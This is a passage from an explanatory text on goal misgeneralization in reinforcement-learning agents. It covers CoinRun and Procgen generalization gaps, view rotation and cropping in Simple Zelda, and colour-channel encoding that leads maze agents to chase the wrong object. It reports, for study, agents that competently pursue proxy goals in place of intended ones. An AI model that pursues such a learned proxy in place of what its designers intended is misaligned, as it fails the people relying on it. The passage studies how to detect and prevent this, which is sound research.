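| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

In CoinRun the gap nearly disappears by 16,000 levels, but in the mazes it is still almost 12 points. The maze agents need memory to explore well, and Cobbe and colleagues suggest this makes it harder to generalise.

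Sometimes replacing a CoinRun agent's chosen action with a random one during training also improved its performance on new levels. With 500 training levels, this helped more than any of the standard remedies the researchers tried, including altering the images. The result fits the explanation for the Sonic timer, because random actions change when the agent reaches each obstacle and so make a memorised schedule less useful.

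Across the Procgen games, Cobbe and colleagues found that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test performance. They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, where finishing one led to the next, as in many commercial video games. In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. But when the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

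In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) studied how agents perform when the test levels come from a different source than the training levels. One of their games was a simple version of *Zelda*, in which the player must find a key and leave through a door while avoiding or killing enemies. An agent trained on one human-designed level scored 6.97 on that level but did worse than random play on three of the other four. An agent trained on four of the levels scored about 7 to 8 on those and 1.91 on the fifth.

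The researchers then generated a new level for every attempt and made the levels harder each time the agent won. In *Frogs*, where the player crosses roads and rivers to reach a goal at the top of the screen, the resulting agent won 57 percent of difficult generated levels but none of the human-designed ones. Training on generated levels had stopped the agent from overfitting to particular levels, but the agent had overfitted to the level generator instead. One human-designed level has a river on the starting row, which the generator never produced. Justesen and colleagues could not fully explain the failures on the others.

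### Cues that never vary

Adding training levels makes an agent rely less on a cue only if the cue's relation to the right action changes between levels. In CoinRun the layout varies, but the coin is always at the end of the level. The agent trained on unlimited levels saw about two million of them and solved 98 percent of new ones, but it could have done so by pursuing either the coin or the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in just 2 percent of levels, which made pursuing the coin more rewarding than heading for the end, as millions of standard levels had not.

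Similarly, the goal in *Frogs* is always at the top, and Justesen and colleagues suspect that this made it easier for agents to learn to navigate. A policy that goes up would do as well as one that seeks the goal, so we can't tell from these levels which one the agents learned.

A more recent experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues ruled out memorisation as the cause of a wrong goal. They generated a new batch of levels for every round of training, so their maze agents could not succeed by remembering individual levels. The agents' input was a 15-by-15 grid of yes-or-no values, with no scenery to overfit to. The agents still learned proxy goals when too few levels distinguished the proxy from the intended goal. In their version of the keys-and-chests game, ordinary training avoided the problem only when at least about 10 percent of levels had more keys than chests.

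Since 2025, researchers have studied how variety affects much larger systems, including robot policies. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports an experiment that kept one object and increased the number of scenes containing it from 1 to 16. Performance in unseen scenes rose by 36.5 percentage points with one training method and 31 with another. With unseen objects, both methods performed worse than the starting policy, although one recovered as scenes were added. Varying the objects instead was more effective overall. Much as in CoinRun, scenes and objects were separate dimensions of variety, and practice with many scenes did not teach the robot to handle new objects.

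In language-model agents, the corresponding choice is between adding environments, each with its own tools and responses, and adding tasks within existing environments. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that performance improved fastest with the number of environments. When there were few environments, extra tasks brought almost no benefit. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments from zero to nearly 2,000, and the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4 to 38.5 percent, with smaller gains after the first 500. Both results concern competence, and neither shows which goals the agents learned. If a cue accompanied reward in every environment, adding more environments of the same kind would not make the cue a less reliable sign of reward.

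### Masking a cue or randomising it

Blacking out a scoreboard requires the designer to know that the scoreboard is the problem. *Image augmentation*, which randomly alters the pictures during training, requires the designer to know less. The alterations change how the scene looks but not the game itself, so the right action usually stays the same. An agent that relies on a detail the alterations disturb will do worse in training than one that ignores it.

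Bertoin and Rachelson compared several such methods on Procgen, training agents on 200 levels of each game. In *BigFish*, where a fish grows by eating smaller fish, a standard PPO agent scored 18.1 on its training levels but only 4.3 across all levels. RAD and UCB-DraC, which both alter the input images, raised the score across all levels to 9.9 and 9.2, respectively.

Their own method raised it to 19.2 by altering the network's internal features instead of the image. After the last image-processing layer, the features form a coarse grid whose cells still roughly correspond to positions in the picture. During training, the method goes through the grid in random order and sometimes swaps the contents of neighbouring cells. This can make an enemy seem slightly to the left of where it really is without changing the fact that it is an enemy, so the agent cannot depend on the exact arrangement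 of the scene. The swapping stops after training.

On average, feature swapping reduced the gap between training and test scores by 30 percent, but it lowered test scores in three of the 16 games. In CoinRun it raised the score only from 9.0 to 9.1. There is little reason to expect that it changed the goal the agent learned, because going right still leads to the coin when features move by a cell or two, just as it does when part of the image is recoloured.

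Augmentation can also destroy information the agent needs. If random rectangles of the image are covered with random colours, they are as likely to hide an enemy as a cloud of the same size. This augmentation helped in Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun experiments, but Bertoin and Rachelson found that this kind of alteration often worsened performance in the three games where they tried it.

*Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) allows masking and variation to be compared in a single game, a deterministic version of *Pong*. The paper adds a progress bar that counts frames and a set of distracting images to the picture. The images are computed from the state of the game and contain the same information as the game screen in a different form. Each time the game restarted, the program picked one of two ways of drawing them. The tests either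 changed the starting position or used two new ways of drawing the images.

The table gives each agent's *regret*, here meaning how far it fell short of an agent trained directly in the test conditions. Zero is perfect and one is roughly the worst possible. In training, all four agents had a regret of 0.023 or less.

| What the agent saw | Regret from new starting positions | Regret with new distractions |
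|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.655 | 0.699 |
| Everything except the frame counter | 0.001 | 0.642 |
| Only the game field | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Only the frame counter | 0.954 | 0.023 |

The agent that saw only the counter learned a schedule of moves that worked until the starting position changed. It resembles the Sonic agent that saw only the scoreboard. Masking the counter helped much more in Pong than masking the scoreboard did in Sonic, perhaps because the Pong agent could play from the game field alone and only the starting position had changed.

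The distractions switched between two forms in training, but the agents that could see them did not learn to ignore them and failed when new forms appeared. Masking the distractions almost eliminated the regret. Training with more forms might also have worked, as in the linear example, but the experimenters did not test this. Masking was easy here because they had added the distractions and knew exactly where they were. In most games the relevant objects move around, so researchers have tried cropping the view around the agent, or masking everything except selected objects in Atari games.

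### Keeping too much and keeping too little

A mask can also remove the wrong feature and leave the agent with only the shortcut. *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets* demonstrates this in small mazes where an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on the other side. The door was at the north end, centre or south end of a dividing wall. In training, the north door was always red, the centre one green and the south one blue, so the colour alone revealed the route. In the test mazes, every door was grey.

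An agent that saw the unaltered picture had a regret of 0.911 in the test mazes. An agent that saw every key and door in grey from the start had a regret of zero. For a third agent, the experimenters hid the true door among false doors of the same colour. This agent could still solve the training mazes by colour, but its regret in the test mazes was 0.837.

The first and third agents failed for different reasons. The experimenters treated each network as two parts, one that turns the image into a compact internal representation and one that chooses actions from it. They left the first part unchanged and retrained the second in the test mazes. If retraining fixes the agent, the representation must have contained the necessary information, along with irrelevant details that the second part had wrongly relied on. If it doesn't, the representation lacked something essential. For the agent with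 the unaltered picture, retraining removed 0.647 of the 0.911, so most of its failure came from irrelevant details in the representation. For the agent with the hidden door, retraining removed only 0.230 of the 0.837.

When the experimenters reduced the representation's size from 64 channels, the regret due to irrelevant detail fell, but the agent did no better overall. The rest of its regret rose because the smaller representations kept the colour and lost information about the door's location. This is to be expected when the shortcut takes less room to represent than the intended rule. A designer therefore needs to make the spurious cue unreliable or remove it from the input before reducing a network's capacity.

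### Separating lost skill from a wrong goal

Most of these experiments measured reward, and a low reward does not show that an agent has learned a different goal. The CoinRun agent trained on 100 levels failed a third of new levels, but it may have mistimed its jumps. The Sonic agents may have done the same, and they were rewarded for going right in any case. The maze agent that relied on door colours had never seen a grey door, so it may not have known where to go. A more informative test would put a red door in the centre. If the agent went smoothly to the north end, where red doors used to be, that would be evidence that it was competently pursuing the wrong target.

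Sometimes an agent's behaviour has more than one plausible explanation. In *Zelda*, one of the agents that Justesen and colleagues trained on generated levels reliably avoided and killed enemies but only sometimes took the key and left through the door. The agent might have learned to pursue kills, which earn points, instead of the exit, or the mazes might have been too hard for it to navigate. The researchers could not tell which, but testing the agent in an open room with the key and door in plain sight would help distinguish these explanations.

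Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the difference by comparing the reward their agents earned for the intended goal with the reward they would have earned if the proxy had been the real goal. An agent that has lost its skills should score low on both. In levels that separated the goals, their agents scored low on the intended goal and high on the proxy, as goal misgeneralization predicts.

Even this method can miss a spurious cue that doesn't lower the agent's reward. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studies language-model agents that choose between tools, such as a web search. An agent may run an unnecessary search on a maths problem because of an irrelevant feature of the question, ignore the results and still give the right answer. Its reward stays the same, so the test has to measure tool choice instead. It compares how often the agent selects the tool when the same question is presented with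 and without the irrelevant feature.

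## Cropping, centring and rotating the view in Zelda and other games

A direction such as "left" can't be blacked out like a scoreboard, because it doesn't occupy a fixed part of the picture. An agent that has learned to go left relies on how the picture and the controls line up with the room, so removing that cue means changing how the agent sees the whole scene. Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, tested three such changes in simple arcade games. They suspected that agents generalise poorly when they see a game from a fixed overhead position, and better when the view follows the character, as it does in first-person games such as *Doom*.

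### Three edits to the picture

*Centring* shifts the picture so that the avatar, the character the agent controls, is always in the middle, and fills the empty space at the edges with black. *Rotation* turns the picture so that the avatar always faces up. It also turns the controls, so "up" moves the avatar in whatever direction it is facing. *Cropping* shows only a window around the avatar. The window follows the avatar, so a cropped view is always centred too. This leaves six combinations, including the unedited picture.

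Cropping, centring and rotating the view requires only the avatar's position and facing direction. Ye and colleagues trained three agents for each combination of these edits in each game, using A2C, a simpler relative of PPO. The agents received the four most recent frames and had no other memory.

### Simple Zelda

The clearest test of a proxy goal used a simplified version of *Zelda*. The avatar started each attempt in the centre of a room with no inner walls or enemies, facing a random direction, and had to pick up a key and reach a door. The key and the door were to the left of the starting point in all 1,190 training levels and to the right in all 1,190 test levels.

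| What the agent saw | Training levels won | Test levels won |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited view | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Centred | 100.0% | 3.8% |
| Centred and cropped | 100.0% | 14.9% |
| Rotated | 100.0% | 70.5% |
| Centred and rotated | 100.0% | 49.0% |
| Centred, cropped and rotated | 99.9% | 62.9% |

With the unedited view, the agents lost every test level. In recordings from preliminary runs, Ye and colleagues saw agents simply going left, where the key and door had been in training. The agents must have learned more than that, because the key and door could be in many places in the left half of the room. But a habit of starting out to the left did no harm in training, because there was never anything on the right.

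Centring and cropping barely weakened this habit. An agent can press "left" without seeing anything, just as it can go right in CoinRun, so cropping could not prevent the habit. Centring shows the agent where the key is relative to the avatar, but the key still started on the left in every training level, so the agent got little practice with keys on the other side.

Rotation, the edit that did most to remove the proxy, changed the agent's actions as well as its view. Once "up" means "forwards", no single button always moves the avatar towards the left of the room. An agent that starts out facing a random direction has to know which way it is facing before it can go left. If the researchers had rotated the picture but not the controls, pressing "left" would have worked as well as before.

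### Reading direction from the sprite

Rotation hides direction only if nothing in the picture reveals which way the avatar is facing. In the preliminary runs, agents still went left even when their view was cropped, centred and rotated. Ye and colleagues concluded that the agents were using the avatar's *sprite*, the small drawing that represents it on the screen. The sprite turned with the picture, so the arrangement of its pixels showed how far the picture had been turned.

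The agent then needs only four rules to return to its old habit. To move towards the left of the room, it presses "left" if the avatar faces the top of the room, "down" if it faces right, "right" if it faces the bottom and "up" if it faces left. The agent could work out absolute direction from a few pixels. Ye and colleagues compare this with the Sonic agents that used the scoreboard.

They replaced the sprite with a plain coloured square, which improved test performance in every experiment. The win rates in the table come from agents trained with the square. Replacing all the other objects with squares brought no further improvement.

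### Hidden direction or more varied training

Rotation also made the training data more varied. A key on the left of the room could appear above, below, left or right of the avatar, depending on which way the avatar faced, so the agent practised reaching keys on every side. In the unrotated views, the starting direction made no visible difference once the avatar was a square.

The test levels may hardly have been new to the agents with rotated views. The number 1,190 is 35 × 34, the number of ways to place a key and a door in two different cells out of 35. This suggests each set contained every possible arrangement on one side of the room. If the two halves of the room have the same shape, every test level is a training level turned by 180 degrees. An avatar that faces right towards a key in a test level then has the same view as one that faces left towards a key in training.

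By this reasoning, the agents with rotated views should have won almost every test level, but won at most 70.5 percent. Perhaps something in the picture still distinguished left from right, or the two halves did not match exactly. It is also unclear why agents did worse when the view was both centred and rotated. The ranking of the rotated views is uncertain, because each condition had three agents and the standard deviation for rotation alone was 10.4 points.

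Starting the avatar in a fixed direction would not separate the two effects, because the level's left would then always be on the same side of the avatar at the start, and the agent could memorise its opening moves. Ye and colleagues randomised the starting direction for this reason. A better control would keep the fixed view and rotate the training levels, so that keys appeared on every side of the avatar. If an agent trained this way also passed the test, varied training would be enough. The researchers did not run this control, though they describe data augmentation as a side effect of their edits.

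*Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (Charniak, 2020) provides some of the missing evidence, using a simpler game. Charniak trained agents to reach a goal in an empty seven-by-seven grid, then tested them with the goal in cells it had never occupied during training. Centring the view kept the whole grid visible. In a further version, the network used the same weights for every side of the view and for mirror images, so what the agent learned about a goal on its left automatically applied to a goal on its right.

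| Number of training grids | Fixed view: test grids completed | Centred view | Centred view with built-in symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 35% | 89% |
| 4 | 26% | 88% | 97% |
| 16 | 28% | 90% | 100% |

Centring helped a lot when the training goals were in several places, but much less when there was only one. This fits the result in Simple Zelda, where the goals were all on one side. Building symmetry into the network made up most of the difference without extra training grids. However, a network that shares weights in this way learns from each situation much as if it had also been trained on the rotated and mirrored versions. The result therefore shows the value of treating directions alike, but not whether hiding the direction has any further benefit.

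### Three harder games

Ye and colleagues also trained agents on five levels of each of three more complex games. In *Zelda*, the player has to find a key and a door in a walled dungeon with moving enemies. In *Boulder Dash*, the player collects ten diamonds and then heads for an exit while avoiding enemies and falling rocks. In *Solarfox*, the player steers a spaceship that never stops and has to collect diamonds without touching bullets or the edge of the map. The table gives the percentage of levels won, first in training and then on new levels.

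| What the agent saw | Zelda | Boulder Dash | Solarfox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited view | 76.7 / 0.4 | 19.0 / 0.0 | 87.7 / 49.0 |
| Rotated | 81.0 / 1.1 | 12.3 / 0.1 | 29.5 / 1.5 |
| Centred | 78.7 / 1.0 | 30.0 / 0.2 | 87.0 / 86.1 |
| Centred and rotated | 75.0 / 0.9 | 28.3 / 0.0 | 74.0 / 55.1 |
| Centred and cropped | 66.7 / 5.2 | 8.3 / 0.8 | 95.7 / 90.7 |
| Centred, cropped and rotated | 65.7 / 22.0 | 10.7 / 1.0 | 85.5 / 86.4 |

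No single change to the view was best in every game. In Zelda, only combining cropping, centring and rotating made much difference, and even then the agents lost 78 percent of new levels. Ye and colleagues think that the agents memorised the five training levels, and that cropping helped because a small patch of one dungeon looks like patches of many others.

In Solarfox, centring accounted for most of the improvement. The ship's survival depends on how far it is from bullets and edges, and a centred view shows these distances directly. Rotation alone hurt performance, perhaps because the picture turned whenever the ship did while the ship's position in it kept changing. These agents won less than a third of their training levels, so their failure on new ones looks like a lack of skill rather than pursuit of a wrong goal. The win rates for the three games do not show which goals the agents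 learned.

### The cost of hiding the rest of the map

The Boulder Dash agents did badly even in training. Ye and colleagues suspect the reason is that the picture doesn't show how many diamonds the player has collected. An agent without memory can't tell whether it has the ten it needs. Cropping seems to make the problem worse, since the agent can't see which diamonds remain elsewhere on the map. The researchers suggest adding a visual counter or giving the agent memory.

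Cropping causes a similar problem whenever the target can be outside the window. Suppose a key is six cells to the left in one level and six to the right in another, and the window reaches only two cells each way. The agent cannot tell the levels apart at the start. Without memory, it can wander until the key comes into view, but it cannot keep track of where it has looked. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) lists agent-centred views, noise and obstructed vision as causes of missing information, and notes that memory can in principle deal with all of them.

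But memory can also undo the effect of rotation, because an agent that recognises a landmark and remembers every turn it has made since can work out which way it is facing.

Ye and colleagues expect cropping to fail in games where distant events matter, for example if the player has to kill a far-off enemy before it grows stronger. *Scaling, Control and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Level Generators* (Earle, Jiang and Togelius, 2024), a later study from the same laboratory, measured the benefits and drawbacks of a smaller view in agents trained to design mazes rather than play them. Each agent edited a map one tile at a time and earned reward for making a long route from the player to a door. All agents had a centred view, but the window size varied.

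On maps of 16 by 16 tiles, the size used in training, agents that saw the whole map earned an average reward of 51.4, compared with 22.5 for agents with an eight-by-eight window. On maps of 32 by 32 tiles, the small-window agents did better, earning 59.1, while those with the largest window earned −14.7. When the training maps varied in shape, the large window no longer gave an advantage even at the training size. On randomly shaped maps up to 16 by 16 tiles, agents with the small window earned 20.1 and those with the large one earned 18.7.

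Earle and colleagues think the large window allowed agents to memorise a layout. Where a centred view extends beyond the map, it is filled with special border tiles, whose position shows exactly where the agent is. This resembles the sprite problem in Simple Zelda. The black padding in a centred game view reveals the avatar's position on the map in the same way, so centring alone does not hide it.

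An agent can also work with a very small window if it has other ways to keep track of the map. In *Video Game Level Design as a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Problem*, Earle, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had three agents with memory edit the same map. Agents with windows of just three by three tiles earned more reward than agents that saw the whole map, both on maps of the training size (133.5 against 117.5) and on larger ones (374.8 against 260.4). The researchers suggest that the agents stored facts about the whole map in memory and communicated through their edits. The results were more mixed for a single agent, which sometimes did best with a medium-sized window.

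### Compact observations

Cropping to a square is only one way to shorten an observation. *CROP* (Compact Reshaped Observation Processing; Altmann, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) compared three, all of which describe the surroundings relative to the agent.

| Variant | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Radius | The five-by-five block of cells around it |
| Action | Only the four cells it could step into next |
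| Object | The distance and direction to the nearest cell or cells of each type, such as wall, hole or goal |

The first test used a small grid with holes in the floor. Agents gained 50 points for reaching the target, lost one for each step, and lost 50 for falling into a hole, which ended the attempt. Altmann and colleagues used PPO to train agents on one layout, then tested them on another with the holes in different places. Agents with any of the four views, including the full one, learned the best route in training. Those with the Radius or Object view needed about half as many training steps as those with the full view.

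In the test layout, the full-view agents walked straight into a hole, although they had learned to avoid the holes in training. They could reach the target only from the cells next to it. Agents with any of the three compact views took a shortest path. The Radius agents did so from every starting cell, though in training they had always started in the top left corner.

This is good evidence that the compact views taught agents to avoid holes wherever the holes were, but weaker evidence that the agents learned to seek the target. An agent with the Action view cannot see the target until it is next to it, and without memory it cannot track its own position. To find a shortest path, it must have learned a default direction and a way around obstacles. The shift Altmann and colleagues describe changed the holes, so a default direction still led to the target. If the target had been on the other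 side of the grid, this agent would probably have failed for the same reason as the agents that went left in Simple Zelda.

In the second set of tests, agents trained on 100 random seven-by-seven mazes. Agents with the compact views then solved a new maze almost perfectly. Full-view PPO agents did well on that maze for the first 100,000 training steps, but then their score on it fell to nearly the lowest possible, even as they got better at the training mazes. The test used only one new maze, so it may exaggerate the effect.

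In eleven-by-eleven mazes, the best compact view depended on the number of training mazes. Agents trained on one maze did best on new mazes with the Action view, while those with the Object view showed signs of overfitting. With 100 training mazes, only agents with the Radius view performed well. The four cells of the Action view apparently gave too little information for a large set of mazes. The Radius agents could not see the target from their starting point either, but their five-by-five view gave them enough information to find it.

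### Centring without hiding anything

The compact views remove information and also put the agent at the centre of what remains. Many comparisons have this problem of changing two things at once. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) points out that in MiniGrid, a popular set of grid games, switching from the standard agent-centred view to the full grid changes the coordinates as well as how much the agent can see.

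In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) separated the two changes. Their agents followed instructions to put a named object on a bed in a nine-by-nine grid. In training, the agents practised lifting ten objects but put only three of them on the bed. In the test, they had to put the other seven on the bed.

Agents with a fixed view of the whole room succeeded in 40 percent of tests. Agents with a five-by-five window centred on themselves succeeded in 60 percent, although the training task was harder for them. With a centred window large enough to always show the whole room, the success rate was 64 percent, which was not significantly different from the rate with the small window. In this task, the benefit therefore came from centring the view rather than from hiding part of the room.

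Hill and colleagues explain that a centred picture is easier to interpret because the agent is always in the same place. The fixed-view agents often put the wrong object on the bed or ran out of time without acting decisively, which looks more like confusion than a proxy goal. Centring can evidently help an agent reuse a skill with new objects, but it did little to stop the Simple Zelda agents from going left.

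### Centring on the right object

Designers can also centre an observation that isn't a picture. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a list of the objects in a game, with the position and speed of each. Such lists usually give positions relative to a corner of the screen. The researchers instead subtracted the position of a chosen object, the *anchor*, which was usually the player's character. If an object is at p, the anchor at a, and the whole scene shifts by b, the agent receives the same input as before:

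(p + b) − (a + b) = p − a

Across 13 Atari games, replacing screen coordinates with player-centred ones raised a Transformer agent's combined score from 0.54 to 1.10, where 1 is human level. A simpler network's score rose only from 0.62 to 0.77. When the researchers shifted the scene on the screen after training, the Transformer agent lost half its score with screen coordinates and about 1 percent with player-centred ones. In modified versions of the games, it lost 30 percent and 4 percent respectively.

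The results behind these averages varied widely between games. Much of the Transformer's extra gain came from a few games, such as *Asterix*. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the agent with player-centred coordinates scored 2,449 on the level it had trained on but only 214 on the second level. Player-centred coordinates also lowered the Transformer's score in *Pong*, where Derstroff and colleagues suggest that absolute position may matter. All these tests measured scores, and none moved the goal to a side where it had never been in training, as the key test in Simple Zelda did.

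Coordinates can also have a large effect in navigation. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) reports that when an agent in a single room received its goal's position in room coordinates instead of relative to itself, its success rate fell by 40 percent. The agent did no better than when it received no goal position.

Whether the agent benefits depends on which object its coordinates are centred on. Derstroff and colleagues tested this in a game of tag, where the agent has to catch one moving target among five moving distractors. The Transformer agent made 1.8 catches per 500 steps with room coordinates, 22.4 with coordinates centred on the player, and 20.7 with coordinates centred on the target. It made only 0.7 catches when the coordinates were centred on a distractor and 1.4 when they were centred on a fixed landmark. Shifting the whole scene changes neither landmark-centred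 nor player-centred coordinates, so that property alone cannot explain the gain. The agent also needed positions relative to an object that mattered for its next move.

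## How image encoding decides which object a maze agent pursues

The way an image represents an object can affect which of the object's features an agent learns to follow. Langosco and colleagues found an example when they trained the mouse in their maze game to reach a yellow diagonal line instead of cheese in a fixed corner. The line's position was random, so the mouse could not rely on location. They then tested the mouse in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, not counting those in which the only path to the gem led through the red line.

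The only object in each training maze was both yellow and a line, so training could not separate the goal of collecting lines from the goal of collecting yellow objects. Pursuing yellow objects over lines is therefore goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted the agent to collect lines, but intended behavior if they wanted it to collect yellow objects.

The obvious interpretation is that neural networks learn colour more easily than shape. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on pictures in which an object's colour, shape, size and orientation all indicated the correct label, then tested them on pictures in which these cues disagreed. All three kinds of network they trained relied mainly on colour. Their explanation is that a colour rule has a shorter description than a shape rule, and that far more settings of a network's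 weights produce simple rules than complicated ones.

When colour no longer indicated the label, size became the preferred cue. A designer who removes colour to make a network use shape may therefore get a network that uses another unintended cue, such as size.

### Three colour channels

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find the cause of the yellow-line result. Training an agent in the original game took 40 hours, so they built a simpler version in which it took 40 minutes. Every maze was a five-by-five grid with no dead ends, the objects had pure colours, and reaching either object ended the attempt.

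The researchers first trained 100 agents to find a yellow line against textured backgrounds. The agents differed only in their *random seed*, a number that determines the network's starting weights and which training levels are selected. Each agent then faced 1,000 test levels containing a yellow gem and a line of another colour. Competent agents reached an object in about four steps, compared with 96 for random moves. Agents stepped on an invisible object by accident about 20 percent of the time, so the researchers treated an agent that chose an object in 80 percent of levels as fully preferring it.

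When the line was red, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment. When it was green, many agents preferred the line, but others chose the gem. When it was blue, some agents could no longer navigate to either object. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain the difference between red and green, because neither line is yellow.

The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose depends on how a computer stores colour. The agent receives three grids of numbers, called *channels*, which give the amount of red, green and blue at each point. Yellow is full red plus full green with no blue. Against a black background, the objects therefore appear as follows:

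| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Line | Line | Nothing |
| Red line | Line | Nothing | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line | Nothing |
| Blue line | Nothing | Nothing | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem | Nothing |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line using either the red channel or the green one. If it uses only the red channel, it can't see a green line, so it goes to the gem. An agent that uses only the green channel sees both objects, and the green line looks exactly as the yellow one did in training. If it then chooses the line, it must have learned something about shape. An agent that appears to prefer colour may therefore be using a channel in which the line does not appear.

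As with the coin and the wall in CoinRun, training fixes only a sum. Let *r* and *g* be the strength of the agent's response to a line in the red and green channels. The agent finds the yellow line as long as

r + g = 1

The solutions *r* = 1, *g* = 0 and *r* = 0, *g* = 1 work equally well in training, and so does an even split. But a red line produces a response of only *r*, and a green line produces a response of only *g*. The random seed can determine which solution an agent learns, and so which line it later pursues.

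The textured backgrounds complicate this account, because a yellow line can also show up as a dark line in the blue channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the red and green tests came out differently because the textures contain some colours more than others. When they trained another 100 agents against black backgrounds, the results of the two tests were much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green one, these agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

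If the explanation is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, since both choices suggest that the agent relies on the green channel. The two preferences were clearly related, but one accounted for only 56 percent of the variation between agents in the other (R² = 0.56). One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it seems to have learned about both colour and shape.

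Another experiment fits the explanation poorly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background. They expected no goal misgeneralization because the line appears in only one channel. But when they offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the gem. The researchers could not explain this. Perhaps some agents avoided the yellow line because it produces a signal in the green channel, which the target had never done in training. In other tests, agents from this group seemed to avoid green and blue lines, and the researchers suggest the agents may have treated these lines as walls.

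### Rare agents with unusual preferences

A white line appears in all three channels, which gives an agent even more ways to find it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the random seed, and tested how each agent chose between the two objects in each of 11 pairs.

Some of the 512 agents behaved in ways that few or no others did. Only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Two had no preference for a white line over a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel, the only one in which these lines differ. Another did worse than it would have by moving at random when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

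All these agents had the same observation function, reward and learning algorithm. The encoding allowed several solutions, and chance partly determined which one each agent learned. Testing a handful of agents would probably miss the rarer solutions. If one agent in 512 has a certain preference, a designer who trains ten agents has about a 2 percent chance of seeing it.

### Lines that disappear when the image shrinks

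The original experiment also had a problem with image resolution. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. The mazes had up to 25 cells on each side, so a cell in the largest ones was only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking the image completely erased the line in about half the levels, but the gem in only about 20 percent.

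This would favour the gem even if the agent had no preference. Suppose that an agent goes to whichever object it can see, and chooses at random if it can see both or neither. Using the visibility figures from the sample, it would reach the gem in this share of levels:

½ + ½ × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.65

The 89 percent that Langosco and colleagues measured is well above this, so the missing lines probably exaggerated the preference for the gem but did not create it. The first agent that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained in the simplified game also preferred the gem to a red line, and it could see both objects.

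Even when an object was still visible after the image was shrunk, it was only one to four coloured pixels. An agent can't reliably tell a diagonal line from a gem in so few pixels, so colour was almost the only information left. A designer looking at the full-size image would see two clearly different shapes and might wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored one of them.

Shrinking the image may also have affected training. In levels where the yellow line had vanished, the agent earned reward for reaching something it couldn't see. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest it may have learned a search routine for these levels, such as following the left-hand wall.

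### Why an easily extracted feature wins

Hermann and colleagues give a more general account of why networks rely on one feature over another that is equally predictive. They studied two ways of making a feature more available, which are amplifying it, by making it larger or repeating it, and reducing the processing needed to recover it from the input. The features in the maze images differ in both respects. The gem is still visible after the image is shrunk more often than the line is, and a network can read brightness in one channel from a single pixel, whereas it has to combine several pixels to recognise a shape.

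The researchers also derived a formula for a network with one layer of ReLUs, a common kind of nonlinear unit. Let *a* be the amplification of a feature, and let μ measure how far apart the feature's average values are for the two classes that the network must distinguish. A larger μ makes the feature more predictive. According to the formula, the network's output is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

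a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

If the two features are equally predictive, the model relies more on the more amplified one. It can also rely more on the less predictive feature if that feature is amplified enough. A feature that indicates the right class 90 percent of the time has a μ of about 1.28, while one that is right 85 percent of the time has a μ of about 1.04. The model therefore relies more on the 85 percent feature once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times that of the 90 percent feature. A feature that is right only 60 percent of the time would need to be about five times as amplified as the 90 percent feature.

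The derivation relies on several approximations, so these thresholds are only a guide. But the general pattern held in experiments, including the one with the circle and the square. Deeper networks also relied more on the amplified feature. Hermann and colleagues also trained a network to classify birds in photographs whose backgrounds usually matched the type of bird. When they made the background smaller or removed its colour, the network classified more birds correctly in photographs where the background didn't match. A designer can therefore sometimes weaken a spurious cue without removing it.

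### Cheese on a dish

Abdel Sadek and colleagues directly tested how encoding affects an agent's goal, using their maze where the cheese usually lies on a dish. Reaching either object ends the attempt, but only the cheese earns a reward. The agent's input consists of yes-or-no grids. One marks the walls, one the mouse and one the cheese, and in the main experiments six identical grids marked the dish.

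The five extra copies contain no new information. The researchers added them because the cheese and the dish would otherwise be equivalent inputs to the network whenever both were in the same place, and because they wanted a clearer case of goal misgeneralization. An appendix describes experiments with different numbers of copies.

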